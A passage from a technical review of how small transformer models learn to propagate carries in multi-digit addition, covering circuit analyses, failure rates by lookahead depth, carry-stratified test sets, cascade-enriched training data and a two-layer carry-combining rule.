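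Quirke and Barez next divided the training questions by the operations they required and plotted the loss for each group and each digit. The curves for Base Add and Use Carry 1 both fell steeply, with Base Add ahead, as expected, since adding a carry to a digit only helps once the digit itself is right. The curve for Use Sum 9 kept jumping up and down. In individual cases, they found that the model had a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column, and a high loss on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two or more.

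If the model fails on only some cascades, the jumps in the loss come from chance differences between batches. Each training step used a fresh batch of 64 questions. With uniform sampling, a batch contains on average 0.86 sums with a cascade of length 2 or more. Some batches have none and others have two or three, so the loss rises and falls with the number of these sums in the batch. A curve that averaged over all questions would hide most of this movement.

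They wrote more than 100 questions by hand, covering every type of question at every digit where it can occur, and kept them out of the training data. Some were simple, such as 25 + 79 and 41127 + 10880, while others had cascades, such as 123 + 877 (length 2) and 81818 + 18182 (length 4). They ran their ablations on these questions and 64 random ones. On average, the random questions would have included fewer than one cascade that the model gets wrong.

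The problem is not visible in the paper's table of final losses by question type. The loss is 0.021 for questions that need only Base Add, 0.001 for those with direct carries, and less than 0.001 for those that need Use Sum 9, so the hardest type looks easiest. Quirke and Barez warn that the figures are "not very informative" because the three types differ so much in frequency, making up 61%, 33% and 6% of the enriched training data.

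These percentages fit a count of individual digits but can hardly refer to whole questions, since only about 5% of uniformly drawn five-digit sums have no carry. Under uniform sampling, about 61% of the five lower answer digits receive no carry, 36% receive one directly from the column below, and 3% receive one that has passed through a column summing to 9. If the percentages do count digits, the enrichment roughly doubled the share of the last group.

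The table is also misleading because its Use Sum 9 row mixes sums the model can do with sums it cannot. The example in that row, 17811 + 22222 = 40033, has a cascade of length 1. In uniform data, only about 8% of the questions with a cascade have one of length 2 or more. Including the easier sums lowers the row's average loss, but not enough to explain the reported value. If the model has a loss of about 2.4 on one digit of each failed sum, the average over all six digits is 0.4 for those sums and about 0.03 for the whole group, more than 30 times the reported value. The sample behind the table probably contained few or no long cascades. Quirke and Barez say the overall losses were reached after 5,000 rounds of 64 questions. If the losses by type come from the last round alone, the Use Sum 9 figure may be based on about four questions.

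The losses for individual digits are equally unhelpful. The tens digit has the highest loss, 0.046, even though it depends on a carry from just one column. The two most significant digits, where most long cascades end, have losses below 0.001.

### Predicted and measured failure rates

The circuit makes a prediction that anyone can check without opening the model. The previous section's formula gives the share of uniformly drawn sums that a rule with a fixed lookahead depth gets wrong. With five-digit numbers, depths 1, 2 and 3 lead to clearly different rates. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer, three-head model again and counted its failures on a million addition questions. They also give its answer to 555 + 446 = 1001, which has a cascade of length 2:

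| | Share of questions failed | Failures per million | Answer to 555 + 446 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 17.4% | 173,925 | 0901 |
| Depth 2 | 1.35% | 13,500 | 0001 |
| Depth 3 | 0.09% | 900 | 1001 |
| Retrained model | 1.26% | 12,621 | 0901 |

The failure rate is close to the prediction for depth 2 and differs from the other two by more than a factor of ten. It also rules out a rule that checks two columns and adds a carry when both sum to 9, which would fail on about 2.35% of questions. But these predictions all assume uniform sampling, and Quirke and colleagues do not state how they drew the million questions. They enriched their training data with cascades and wrote a separate set of validation questions by hand, so it isn't safe to assume uniform sampling throughout the paper.

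The million test questions were probably uniform or nearly so, though the evidence is indirect. A depth-3 model could reach a failure rate of 1.26% only if cascades of length 3 or more were about 14 times as common in the test as in uniform data. The original one-layer model got 45 + 55 right, which a depth-1 model would get wrong, and 445 + 555 wrong, which a depth-3 model would get right. It therefore had a depth of 2, at least on these sums. If the retrained model learned the same rule, a test with many extra cascades would have produced a failure rate well above 1.35%. Because this argument infers uniformity from the result, uniformity cannot also serve as independent support for the result.

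If the sampling was uniform, the small difference between the measured 12,621 failures and the predicted 13,500 is also real, since chance would move the count by only about 115 in either direction. In that case, the model does slightly better than the pseudocode. The improvement is probably in the leading digit, which has no column of its own to add, leaving one head free to read a third column below it. A third of the predicted failures, 4,500 per million, have a wrong leading digit and no other error. A model that always got these sums right would fail 9,000 times per million. Getting about a fifth of them right would match the measured count.

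The answer 0901 is harder to reconcile with the rest. At depth 2, the hundreds digit of 555 + 446 is 0, because the tens column sums to 9 and the units column generates a carry. The model's 9 means it used only the tens column. If it did so regularly for the hundreds digit alone, it would fail on 4.5% of uniformly sampled questions, more than three times the measured rate.

The paper's descriptions of the limit are ambiguous. Quirke and colleagues write that the original model could cascade a carry across two digits but not three. If that count includes the column where the carry starts, the model fails from length 2 onward, which is consistent with the 1.26%. If it counts only passing columns, the model fails from length 3 onward, and the expected rate is 0.09%. Under either reading, the model would get the hundreds digit of 555 + 446 right. The answer 0901 may illustrate what happens when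 a model uses only direct carries, or it may be a rare extra error. Quirke and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone can check by running this sum.

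## Test sets built by cascade length

Quirke and Barez exposed the two-column limit with about a hundred questions they wrote by hand. A short program can produce any number of such questions for any cascade length, because the path of every carry depends only on whether each column generates, passes or blocks a carry. The program chooses these column types first, then fills in digits that fit.

### Choosing the carries before the digits

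Suppose a tester wants a ten-digit sum with a cascade of length 6. The program picks a starting column, here the tens, makes it generating and makes the next six columns passing. The column above those must be generating or blocking, since another passing column would lengthen the cascade. The remaining columns can have any type as long as they don't create a longer cascade elsewhere. For each column, the program then draws one of the 45 generating, 10 passing or 45 blocking digit pairs:

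| Column, from the units | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type (generating, passing, blocking) | G | B | P | P | P | P | P | P | G | B |
| First number | 7 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Second number | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Answer digit | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the question 7238057461 + 6461942583 = 13700000044, the carry from the tens column changes the next six digits from 9 to 0 and raises the digit in the ninth column from 6 to 7. A million uniformly drawn ten-digit sums contain about two cascades this long. A model that works out each digit separately with a lookahead depth of 3 would answer 13699900044, which is too small by 100,000.

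Changing the second number's tens digit from 8 to 2 produces a matching question without the cascade. The tens column then sums to 8, so no carry enters the run of nines, and the answer is 13699999984. The depth-3 model answers this question correctly. A model that adds a carry whenever it finds only nines answers the original correctly but gets this one wrong.

Questions made this way can also improve the estimate of accuracy on random sums. The program has to draw the digit pairs within each type with equal probability and choose the free columns in their natural proportions, so that the questions at each cascade length are a fair sample of the random sums with that length. The tester then multiplies the error rate at each length by the known frequency of that length and adds up the results. The total is the estimated error rate on random sums, and it includes errors on cascades that a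 random test would almost certainly not contain.

### Covering every carry pattern

Each column has one of three types, so an n-digit sum has 3^n possible carry patterns. For ten digits that is 59,049, few enough to test every one. A random test of a million questions, about 17 times as many, covers only about 41,700 of the patterns. Nearly all the patterns it misses have four or more passing columns.

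A test with one question per pattern makes a short lookahead much easier to see. The table compares the share of wrong answers for a model that leaves out the carry whenever every column it checks sums to 9:

| Lookahead depth | Errors on uniform ten-digit sums | Errors with one question per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 0.18% |

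Even in this test, only 108 of the patterns contain a cascade of length 6 or more, and only one has a cascade of length 9, so an average over the whole test would still hide a failure on long cascades. Testing every pattern also becomes impractical for longer numbers, since 20-digit numbers have about 3.5 billion patterns. A carry-stratified test solves both problems by using a fixed number of questions for each cascade length and reporting each accuracy separately.

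The test covers every pattern but not every sum. About 4.1 trillion sums share the pattern of the worked example, and the test includes only one of them. If the program draws the digits at random, every digit pair still appears in every column hundreds of times across the 59,049 questions, but nearly every combination of particular digits in several columns stays untested. Errors can depend on such combinations, as with the Neural GPU that failed on certain single-digit products after they were padded with zeros.

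Always filling passing columns with the same digits is especially risky, because a model may have seen the resulting sum before. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched about 2.6 million public training records for the sums in an addition test. Of the 98 different four-digit sums, only 9999 + 1 = 10000 turned up, in which the carry cascades through every column. A model could answer that sum from memory without any carry rule.

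### What a fair test has to control

If every run of nines in a test receives a carry, a model can pass by always adding one to the run. The test also needs runs that receive no carry, some above a blocking column and some starting at the units column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) has a separate test set for the shortest runs without a carry, with sums such as 256 + 142 = 398.

Some sums look like full cascades but stop early. In 555555 + 443445 = 999000, a carry leaves the units and passes through two columns, then stops at the thousands column, where the digits add up to only 8. A model that reacts to the repeated fives and fours might answer 1000000, the correct answer to 555555 + 444445. Dalton included 16 such "carry distractors" at each number length, along with 16 sums in which a carry crosses every column.

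A model that makes no errors on a group of 16 questions could still have a true error rate as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 questions and no errors, the limit is 0.6%. Repeated questions make a small group even less informative, and Dalton's 128 questions at each number length contained only 98 different sums.

The position of the cascade matters too. In a ten-digit sum, a cascade of length 3 can start in any of seven columns, but one of length 9 can start only in the units column and always ends in the extra leading digit. If a model fails on the length-9 sums, the cause could be the cascade's length or trouble with that leading digit. Short cascades that also end in the leading digit help to distinguish these causes.

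The numbers should also have the same digit count at every cascade length. Otherwise the longest cascades appear only in the longest numbers, and a model may fail on those because it has trouble with their format.

### Telling a new layout from a failed carry

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, showed how large this effect of format can be. Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. The tests then added one difficulty at a time:

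| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Format used in training | 49+07=056 |
| Same numbers, written with three digits | 049+007=0056 |
| Three-digit numbers, no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 |
| Three-digit numbers, carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 |
| Carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 |

The standard model answered 92% of the sums correctly in the training format and 0.08% when the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number. The carries were unchanged, so the drop came entirely from the layout. Someone who had tested sums such as 782 + 289 without first making this comparison would have seen a score near zero and could easily have blamed the carries.

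When Shintani included the three-digit layout in the training data, accuracy on the layout test rose to 44%, but the model still got none of the true three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds right. The training sums never exceeded 198, so their hundreds digit was always the carry from the tens column, 0 or 1. The model had learned to use that position as a carry signal, and scored the carry value above the correct digit there. Training on targeted examples reversed this ranking, while training on the same amount of repeated old data did not. The model still answered at most 4.5% of the sums in any three-digit test correctly, because it now often got the upper digits right and the lower ones wrong.

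Errors with a clear link to the carry became visible only after further training had fixed most of that problem in a larger model. The remaining errors were mostly in the tens digit, which tended to be too low when the tens column sent no carry to the hundreds column and too high when it did. However, the tests do not separate cascades by length. The example 289 + 173 has two carries but no passing column, and 782 + 289 has a cascade of length 1.

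Shintani also compared ways of holding back questions for testing, using a simple lookup table of column facts. Each fact gives the answer digit and outgoing carry for two digits and an incoming carry. When a random 20% of the two-digit sums were held back, the table answered all of them, because the other 80% contained every fact it needed. When the sums with sustained carries were held back instead, it answered none, because each required a fact missing from the remaining sums. A fair test of long cascades therefore leaves the short ones in the training data, since a model trained without any cascades can fail for lack of a column fact even if its method of moving carries is sound.

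### Hard sums with few cascades

A test can look difficult and still contain hardly any cascades. Zhao and colleagues trained models to add two, three or four numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 999, with reversed output, and chose versions with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary questions. They then used three harder tests:

| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
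| Numbers with the same hundreds and tens digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The test of close numbers contains no cascades when only two numbers are added. Two identical digits have an even sum, so the hundreds and tens columns can never sum to 9. The score of 99.98% therefore provides no evidence about cascades. The test of maximal carries, which includes sums like 999 + 999, provides little more. If its questions were sampled evenly from those that fit the rule, about 70% had no passing column.

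Totals close to 1,000 are a much better test. A total of 999 requires three columns that each sum to 9 and no carry, as in 890 + 109. A total of 1,000 requires a cascade of length 2 unless both numbers end in 0. In an even sample of all pairs with totals from 998 to 1,002, 48% of questions would have such a cascade, compared with 0.45% of ordinary three-digit sums. Another 38% would have at least two consecutive columns that sum to 9 without a carry.

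The error rate on this test was 1.97%, compared with 0.01% for maximal carries, which suggests that errors depend more on passing columns than on the number of carries. Zhao and colleagues report one score for all five totals, so it is unclear which kind of run caused the errors. They also had the models pick digits partly at random, so some errors may have occurred even where the correct digit was the most probable.

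The test of maximal carries gets harder as the number of operands grows. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, and many more columns need that carry to reach the required total. In an even sample, the tens column would depend on its incoming carry in 18% of questions with two numbers, 45% with three and 71% with four. This may explain part of the drop from 99.99% to 95.17%. But adding four numbers is also harder in general, and because the cutoff on ordinary questions was 97%, the four-number model could have been weaker from the start.

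### Equal numbers of questions at every length

Lee and colleagues built a test set for the models that had trained on their own answers to longer and longer sums. It had at least 500 questions for each maximum number of cascading carries, up to 20 (a cascade of length 19). On the longest cascades, accuracy was near-perfect for reversed output and 80% for forward output. Chance accounts for only about 3.5 percentage points in either direction with 500 questions, so it doesn't explain the gap.

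Of the 50,000 random 19-digit sums in the last round of self-training, only about three would have contained a cascade of length 5 or more. If a model answered those incorrectly, it was then trained on its own wrong answers. In some runs, a filter with a two-digit threshold removed answers that were too short, but a missed carry shortens an answer by at most one digit, so the filter would not have caught these errors.

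The drop with forward output could come from the length of the cascade or from the extra leading digit, which the model writes first. A cascade of length 19 has only one possible position in a 20-digit sum, and it always determines that digit. The comparison with reversed output also does not isolate the effect of output order, because Lee and colleagues reversed the two input numbers as well. Their grouping ignores runs of nines that receive no carry, so the scores do not measure how often a model adds a carry where none arrives.

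### Filling in the confident digits first

Kim and No varied both the length of the run of nines and the order in which a model writes its answer. They studied masked diffusion models, transformers that start with every answer position blank and can fill them in any order. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the digit at every blank position. The usual method then fills in the digit with the highest probability and leaves it fixed.

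With this order, the model can commit to a digit before working out the carry it depends on. In 2555 + 1448 = 4003, a cascade from the units raises the thousands digit from 3 to 4. Since 2 + 1 = 3, 3 looks like an obvious answer for that digit. If the model fills it in while the lower digits are still blank, it cannot correct it later, and the answer becomes 3003. Filling in the units first, as reversed output does, avoids the problem.

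Kim and No trained small two-layer models on 20,000 uniformly drawn 32-digit sums. That many sums should contain about 25 cascades of length 4 or more, and probably none of length 6 or more. The test set, also made up of 32-digit sums, had 10,000 random sums and 500 for each of five minimum run lengths. The runs did not have to receive a carry.

They compared three training methods. Random masking blanks out answer digits at random. PUMA uses partly filled answers of the kind that the confident-first method produces, and PAPL gives extra weight to digits that the model already predicts well. The table gives exact-match accuracy when the model fills in its most confident digit first, with a final row for the units-first order:

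| Test questions | Random masking | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sums | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Run of at least 4 | 99.8% | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Run of at least 12 | 99.6% | 86.4% | 61.8% |
| Run of at least 20 | 98.4% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Run of at least 24 | 99.4% | 86.8% | 25.4% |
| Run of at least 28 | 99.2% | 90.8% | 2.6% |
| Run of at least 28, units first | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |

The three models perform almost identically on random sums, but on the longest carry cascades one is almost always right and another almost always wrong. Having the models fill in the units first also shows whether a failure is due to the order in which they fill in the digits. The PUMA model can resolve a carry across 28 columns in a suitable order, whereas the PAPL model fails in either order.

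Nearly all errors of the first two models were in the digit just above the run. In 751 cases, the PUMA model filled in this digit before any digit of the run. Each time, the digit fit the rule of assuming an incoming carry if the column itself generates one, and none if the column blocks. But there is no way to tell from a column's own digits whether a carry arrives from below. The assumption, and therefore the answer digit, was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310. The wrong digits were one too low where a carry arrived at a blocking column and one too high where none arrived at a generating column. A test without carry-free runs would have missed the digits that were too high.

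LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained on ordinary text, showed the same weakness. On 200 sums with carry cascades of length 28, it solved 183 when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and all 200 when it started from the units digit.

Kim and No's figures also show that the position of a run can matter a great deal. In 219 of the 2,500 questions with long runs, the run reached the top column, so only the extra leading digit lay above it. The PUMA model failed on one of these and on 332 of the other 2,281. The leading digit has no operand digits, so nothing in its column could lead the model to answer prematurely. A test in which every carry crossed the entire number would have missed almost all of this model's errors.

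## Training data enriched with cascades

Quirke and Barez noted that their one-layer model had trouble with sums that cause long carry cascades, such as 999,999,999 + 1. They suggested adding such sums to the training data or changing the architecture. Which remedy works depends on why the model fails. If the training data contained too few long cascades, adding more should teach the model the missing part of the rule. If a single layer is too shallow to learn the whole rule, extra cascades will not help, but extra layers might. Researchers have tried both remedies, often together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

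### Forcing columns to sum to 9

The most direct way to enrich the data is to add runs of passing columns to random sums. Quirke and colleagues draw two random numbers, pick one, and select a random subset of its digits. They replace each selected digit with the digit that makes its column sum to 9.

If the program selects the tens and hundreds digits of the second number in 38257 + 24615, it changes the tens digit from 1 to 4, because 5 + 4 = 9, and the hundreds digit from 6 to 7, because 2 + 7 = 9. The new sum is 38257 + 24745 = 63002, where the carry from the units travels through both columns. Quirke and colleagues alter 60% of the training questions to produce known hard cases and leave the other 40% random.

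The recipe leaves it to chance whether a carry enters the run. If the first number were 38251, the units column would sum to 6, and the answer would be 62996. Unselected columns are equally likely to be generating or blocking, so the data contain many runs with an incoming carry and many without, and a model can't succeed by always adding a carry to a run of nines. All ten passing digit pairs remain equally common because the digit in the other number is still random.

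Quirke and colleagues do not report the probability that the program selects a digit. If that probability is one half, a column in an altered question is passing with probability 0.55 and generating with probability 0.225. The 2.56 million training questions of their ten-digit model would then include about 1,600 cascades of length 9, while the same number of uniformly drawn questions would almost certainly include none.

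### Balancing the number of carries

An earlier recipe balances the number of carries in a sum. Lee and colleagues built a training set of 10,000 sums: all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums. They filtered random three-digit sums so that the whole set had about 2,500 sums each with zero, one, two and three carries. They then compared this set with two others, using the same six-layer model and forward output:

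| Training data | All test sums | No carries | One carry | Two carries | Three carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.74% | 95.88% | 98.61% | 98.74% | 94.98% |
| More short numbers | 98.13% | 98.87% | 98.64% | 98.13% | 95.93% |
| More short numbers, balanced carries | 98.29% | 98.38% | 97.56% | 99.02% | 98.22% |

The error rate on sums with three carries fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and most of the improvement came from balancing the carries. Accuracy on sums with one carry dropped by about one percentage point.

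However, this recipe adds few long cascades. Among three-digit sums with three carries, about two-thirds have every column generating its own carry, and only about 3% have a cascade of length 2. The balanced set therefore had about 80 such cascades, compared with about 45 in 10,000 uniformly drawn sums.

Zhao and colleagues studied a different task, comparing two four-digit numbers, and balanced their data on the property that makes it difficult. Equal leading digits in this task work like passing columns in addition, because they leave the decision to the next digit. Long runs of equal leading digits are rare in random pairs, so they sampled from five equally likely groups, each with a different guaranteed number of equal leading digits. An equivalent training set for addition would have equal numbers of sums at each cascade length.

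### Starting with many carries

A third recipe uses many carries early in training and then phases them out. In *MicroAdder* (2026), Zarechnev and Claude (an AI model made by Anthropic) describe a transformer with 57 parameters that adds ten-digit numbers. They built it for AdderBoard, a challenge to find the smallest transformer that can learn this task. The model has one layer and one attention head, and it reads and writes numbers from the units digit up. It answered all 10,010 of the challenge's test questions correctly. Zarechnev and Claude do not break this score down by cascade length, and 10,010 uniformly drawn questions would contain only about three cascades of length 4 or more.

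Zarechnev also published the code on GitHub as evindor, with a short description of the training recipe. At first, 80% of the training examples are carry-heavy. This share falls steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000, and the last 15,000 steps use no added carries. An earlier version removed the carry-heavy examples whenever the model got more than 90% of digits right. When these examples had made up a large share of the data, accuracy dropped after their removal, the program put them back, and the cycle repeated without the model settling.

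About one random seed in ten learned to add with 30% carry-heavy examples and the earlier rule for removing them, while all three seeds learned with 80% carry-heavy examples and the fixed schedule. Zarechnev and Claude describe this as an increase from about 10% to 100%. The new recipe almost certainly helped, because three successes in a row would be very unlikely at a true rate of 10%. But three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100%, since even a true rate of 37% would give three successes 5% of the time.

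The two versions also differed in the share of carry-heavy examples, the schedule and the number of parameters (75 in the first and 74 in the second), so comparing them can't show how much the extra carries contributed. For the final 57-parameter model, Zarechnev and Claude list only one successful seed. Zarechnev calls the write-up a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper".

The extra carries helped MicroAdder learn to add at all, whereas the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez could already add and failed only on rare sums. In a successful MicroAdder run, exact-match accuracy suddenly rises from near zero to above 90%, which never happened with the failed seeds.

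MicroAdder shows that one layer can be enough when the output starts with the units digit, as Cho and colleagues had proved. Whether addition needs more layers is therefore mainly a question about forward output, which starts with the highest digit.

### What more data did not fix

Quirke and Barez added extra cascades to the training data of their one-layer model, but it still failed once a carry had to pass through two columns. Quirke and colleagues later increased the share of cascades further, which made training faster but did not lower the loss.

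That result is weaker evidence against the data explanation than it seems, because adding cascades to the training data also makes the questions harder. On uniformly drawn five-digit sums, a model that used a two-column rule and assigned the best possible probabilities would have a loss of about 0.008. If 60% of the questions came from the recipe above, and each digit had an even chance of being selected, the same model would have a loss of about 0.07. A model could therefore get better at cascades while its training loss stayed the same.

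Quirke and colleagues also tried several changes to the model and its format, none of which reduced the loss:

- using four or five attention heads in the single layer instead of three
- replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", to give the model more steps before its first answer digit
- starting every answer with a plus sign
- using two layers with two heads each

The smallest model that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each.

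The first three failures would be expected if the model has too few layers. A one-layer model cannot store a carry for later use, so it cannot build on a carry it has already computed, even with extra heads or positions. With a second layer, the heads in that layer can read the first layer's results.

Models with two layers and two heads per layer also failed, so depth alone was not enough. A second layer adds an MLP and more parameters, so these trials do not separate the effect of an extra step of computation from that of a larger network.

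The clearest comparison is between two five-digit models with the same seed and three heads per layer. After 30,000 training steps, the one-layer model had a loss of 0.094 and failed on 1.26% of questions. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.000000016 after only 15,000 steps and made no errors on a million questions. The one-layer model's loss is far above the 0.008 expected on uniform data, which suggests that its training data were heavily enriched too. If both models used the same training recipe, the second layer accounts for the better accuracy.

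### Two-layer models on enriched data

Quirke and colleagues trained 15 two-layer addition models with three heads per layer and tested each one on a million questions:

| Digits | Models | Training steps | Final loss, in billionths | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15,000 and 40,000 | 16 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 15,000 to 40,000 | 2 to 17 | 2 for one model, 0 for the others |
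| 7, 8 and 9 | 1 each | 45,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 40,000 | 7 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 50,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 50,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 50,000 | 63 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 60,000 | 5,500 | 199 |
| 15 | 1 | 80,000 | 86 | 10 |

The models made 0 to 3 errors per million from 5 to 13 digits, then 199 at 14 digits and 10 at 15. Length alone cannot explain the result at 14 digits, because the 15-digit model did much better. The 14-digit model trained for fewer steps, and its final loss was 64 times higher, so it may have needed more training. An unlucky run is just as plausible, because there was only one model at each of these lengths.

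The low failure counts do not show that the models can handle cascades of any length. If the million questions were drawn uniformly, a model with a lookahead depth of 6 would fail on about 1.8 ten-digit questions and 3.2 thirteen-digit questions, which is close to the counts in the table. A depth of 5 would produce about 22 failures at ten digits, so the test rules out a depth of 5 or less.

Quirke and colleagues also report that their models solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, where the carry passes through nine columns. This is better evidence about long cascades than the failure counts, although a single sum cannot give a failure rate. The 14-digit model's failure rate does not match any fixed depth, since a depth of 4 would give 450 failures per million and a depth of 5 would give about 40.

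### Two layers without enrichment

Measuring how much the enriched data contributed would require a two-layer model trained without it. Kruthoff trained such models on a random 30% of all pairs of numbers with up to three digits whose sum is below 1,000. All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, while the one-layer models trained on the same data did not. Extra depth can therefore help without any change to the data.

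But these sums are too short to test long cascades. With totals below 1,000, no carry can leave the hundreds column, so the longest cascade has length 1. Such cascades occur in 4% of the sums, and the training set contains about 6,000 of them. Kruthoff also trained a two-layer model on four-digit numbers with totals below 10,000, and it too reached perfect accuracy. The longest cascades in those sums have length 2, and the training set contained about 61,000 of them. Neither experiment tests whether a model can learn a rule for cascades that are almost absent from its training data.

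Kruthoff's one-layer models may also have a different weakness from Quirke and Barez's one-layer model, which could handle cascades of length 1. Kruthoff's models had two heads instead of three and processed all positions at once. Their internal values never separated sums that needed a carried 1 from sums that did not.

Kruthoff also kept the depth at two layers and changed the data. After training only on three-digit sums, one model answered about 2% of six-digit sums correctly. Adding 100 random six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples raised this to 93%. Those 100 sums probably contained only one or two cascades of length 2 or more, so most of the gain must have come from training on longer numbers. For models that generate one token at a time, adding 500 six-digit sums brought accuracy on such sums to only 59%, and accuracy on three-digit sums fell.

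The two-layer diffusion models of Kim and No provide stronger evidence that enrichment is not always necessary. The version with random masking handled even the longest runs after training only on uniformly drawn sums. However, these models can fill in the units digit first, which a model with forward output cannot do.

None of these studies trained the same forward-output model with and without added cascades and then tested it on long cascades, so the separate effects of depth and data have not been measured. Retraining the ten-digit, two-layer model on uniform questions and running it on a carry-stratified test would test this directly.

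### Carries in other arithmetic tasks

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows, on a different task, that too little data can cause errors on long carries even in a much deeper network. The study trained 12-layer transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number n and replaces an odd one with 3n + 1. The numbers ranged from 1 to 200,000, with inputs and outputs written in various bases.

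When the model computes 3n + 1 in base 6, the carry out of a digit does not depend on the carry into it. In base 8, it does for the digits 2 and 5, so a carry can pass through a long run of these digits. The model needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. When it had slightly too few training numbers in base 8, its accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of 2s and 5s grew. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had not planned this analysis.

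With 32,000 training numbers, the base-8 models became almost perfect without any enrichment. But the longest runs in this task are far more common than long cascades in ten-digit addition. These runs fill all six digits of a number. The range contains 32 odd six-digit numbers made up only of 2s and 5s, and a random training set of 32,000 would include about five of them. The study therefore shows that more random data can correct errors on long carries when the data include such cases.

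More layers and extra carries in the training data were not enough on their own for transformers to learn multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer models to multiply two four-digit numbers. They skewed the million training examples so that every number of carries, from 0 to 7, was well represented. The model still got only 1% of products right when there were no spaces between digits. With a space between digits, three models got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

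Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the model a separate position in which to prepare the next digit. Without it, the position that holds one digit must also predict the next. They did not train a model on unskewed data, so the effect of the skew is unknown, and they trained only one model without spaces.

### Failures that enrichment misses

Enrichment can add only the hard cases that someone has identified. Quirke and colleagues also trained models to subtract and changed the data each time they found a weakness. The first model did worse when the answer was negative, so they made negative answers more common. It also wrote −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were equal, so they raised the share of such questions in the six-digit data from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

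Even so, five of their seven subtraction-only models failed on between 487 and 6,672 questions per million. These models had two layers with three heads each, the same shape that worked for addition. Borrows can cascade in subtraction as carries do in addition. In 7123 − 6124 = 999, the units column borrows, and the borrow travels through the tens and hundreds because the two digits in each of those columns are equal. Quirke and colleagues say they added borrow cascades to the training data, but none of the three changes they describe makes a random subset of columns equal. Missing examples may therefore explain some of the failures, but they cannot explain all of them, because two eight-digit models that differed only in their seed failed on 1 and 487 questions per million.

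Adding a known type of hard case to the training data may also fail to teach a model the longer versions. The Neural GPU learned from extra examples to carry across 20 digits but usually failed at 30. Some faults are too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. A model whose only error was to write −000000 when subtracting equal numbers would fail on about one random six-digit subtraction in a million. It would still count as accurate by Quirke and colleagues' standard, which is fewer than ten failures per million.

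## How deeper models resolve a carry of any length

Quirke and Barez's one-layer model gets 445 + 555 wrong because its rule stops after two columns. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) proposed that two-layer models learn a rule that works for cascades of any length. The paper's 2026 version, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, states the rule more exactly and adds tests.

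### A third value for columns that sum to 9

The rule gives a generating column the value 1, a blocking column 0, and a passing column U, for uncertain. The units column is an exception. It gets 0 if its digits sum to 9, because nothing carries into it.

To decide whether a digit receives a carry, the rule combines the values of all the columns below it. Combining two values keeps the higher column's value unless it is U, in which case the lower column's value replaces it. With ∘ for this operation and x for any value:

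- 1 ∘ x = 1
- 0 ∘ x = 0
- U ∘ x = x

The units column always has the value 0 or 1, so the result of any combination that includes it can never be U. Each answer digit is the last digit of the column sum plus the incoming carry.

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9 and get U, while the units column sums to 13 and gets 1:

| Digit | Values below it, highest first | Carry in | Column sum plus carry | Digit written |
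|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | U, U, 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | U, 1 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| Units | – | 0 | 13 + 0 = 13 | 3 |

For the thousands digit, U ∘ U gives U, and U ∘ 1 then gives 1. In 555 + 444, the units column also sums to 9, so its value is 0. The last step becomes U ∘ 0 = 0, and the answer is 0999.

The rule suits forward output because it can run left to right as the question comes in. The running value for the leading digit is U after "555+4", stays U after the second 4, and becomes 1 after the 8, just before the equals sign. Once the running value is 0 or 1, no lower column can change it. In 655 + 448 = 1103, the hundreds column sums to 10, which settles the leading digit before the tens column is complete.

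### Combining the columns in any grouping

The operation is associative, meaning (a ∘ b) ∘ c always equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). If a is 0 or 1, both sides equal a. If a is U, both sides equal b ∘ c. A network can therefore start combining columns anywhere, but it has to keep them in order, because 1 ∘ 0 is 1 and 0 ∘ 1 is 0.

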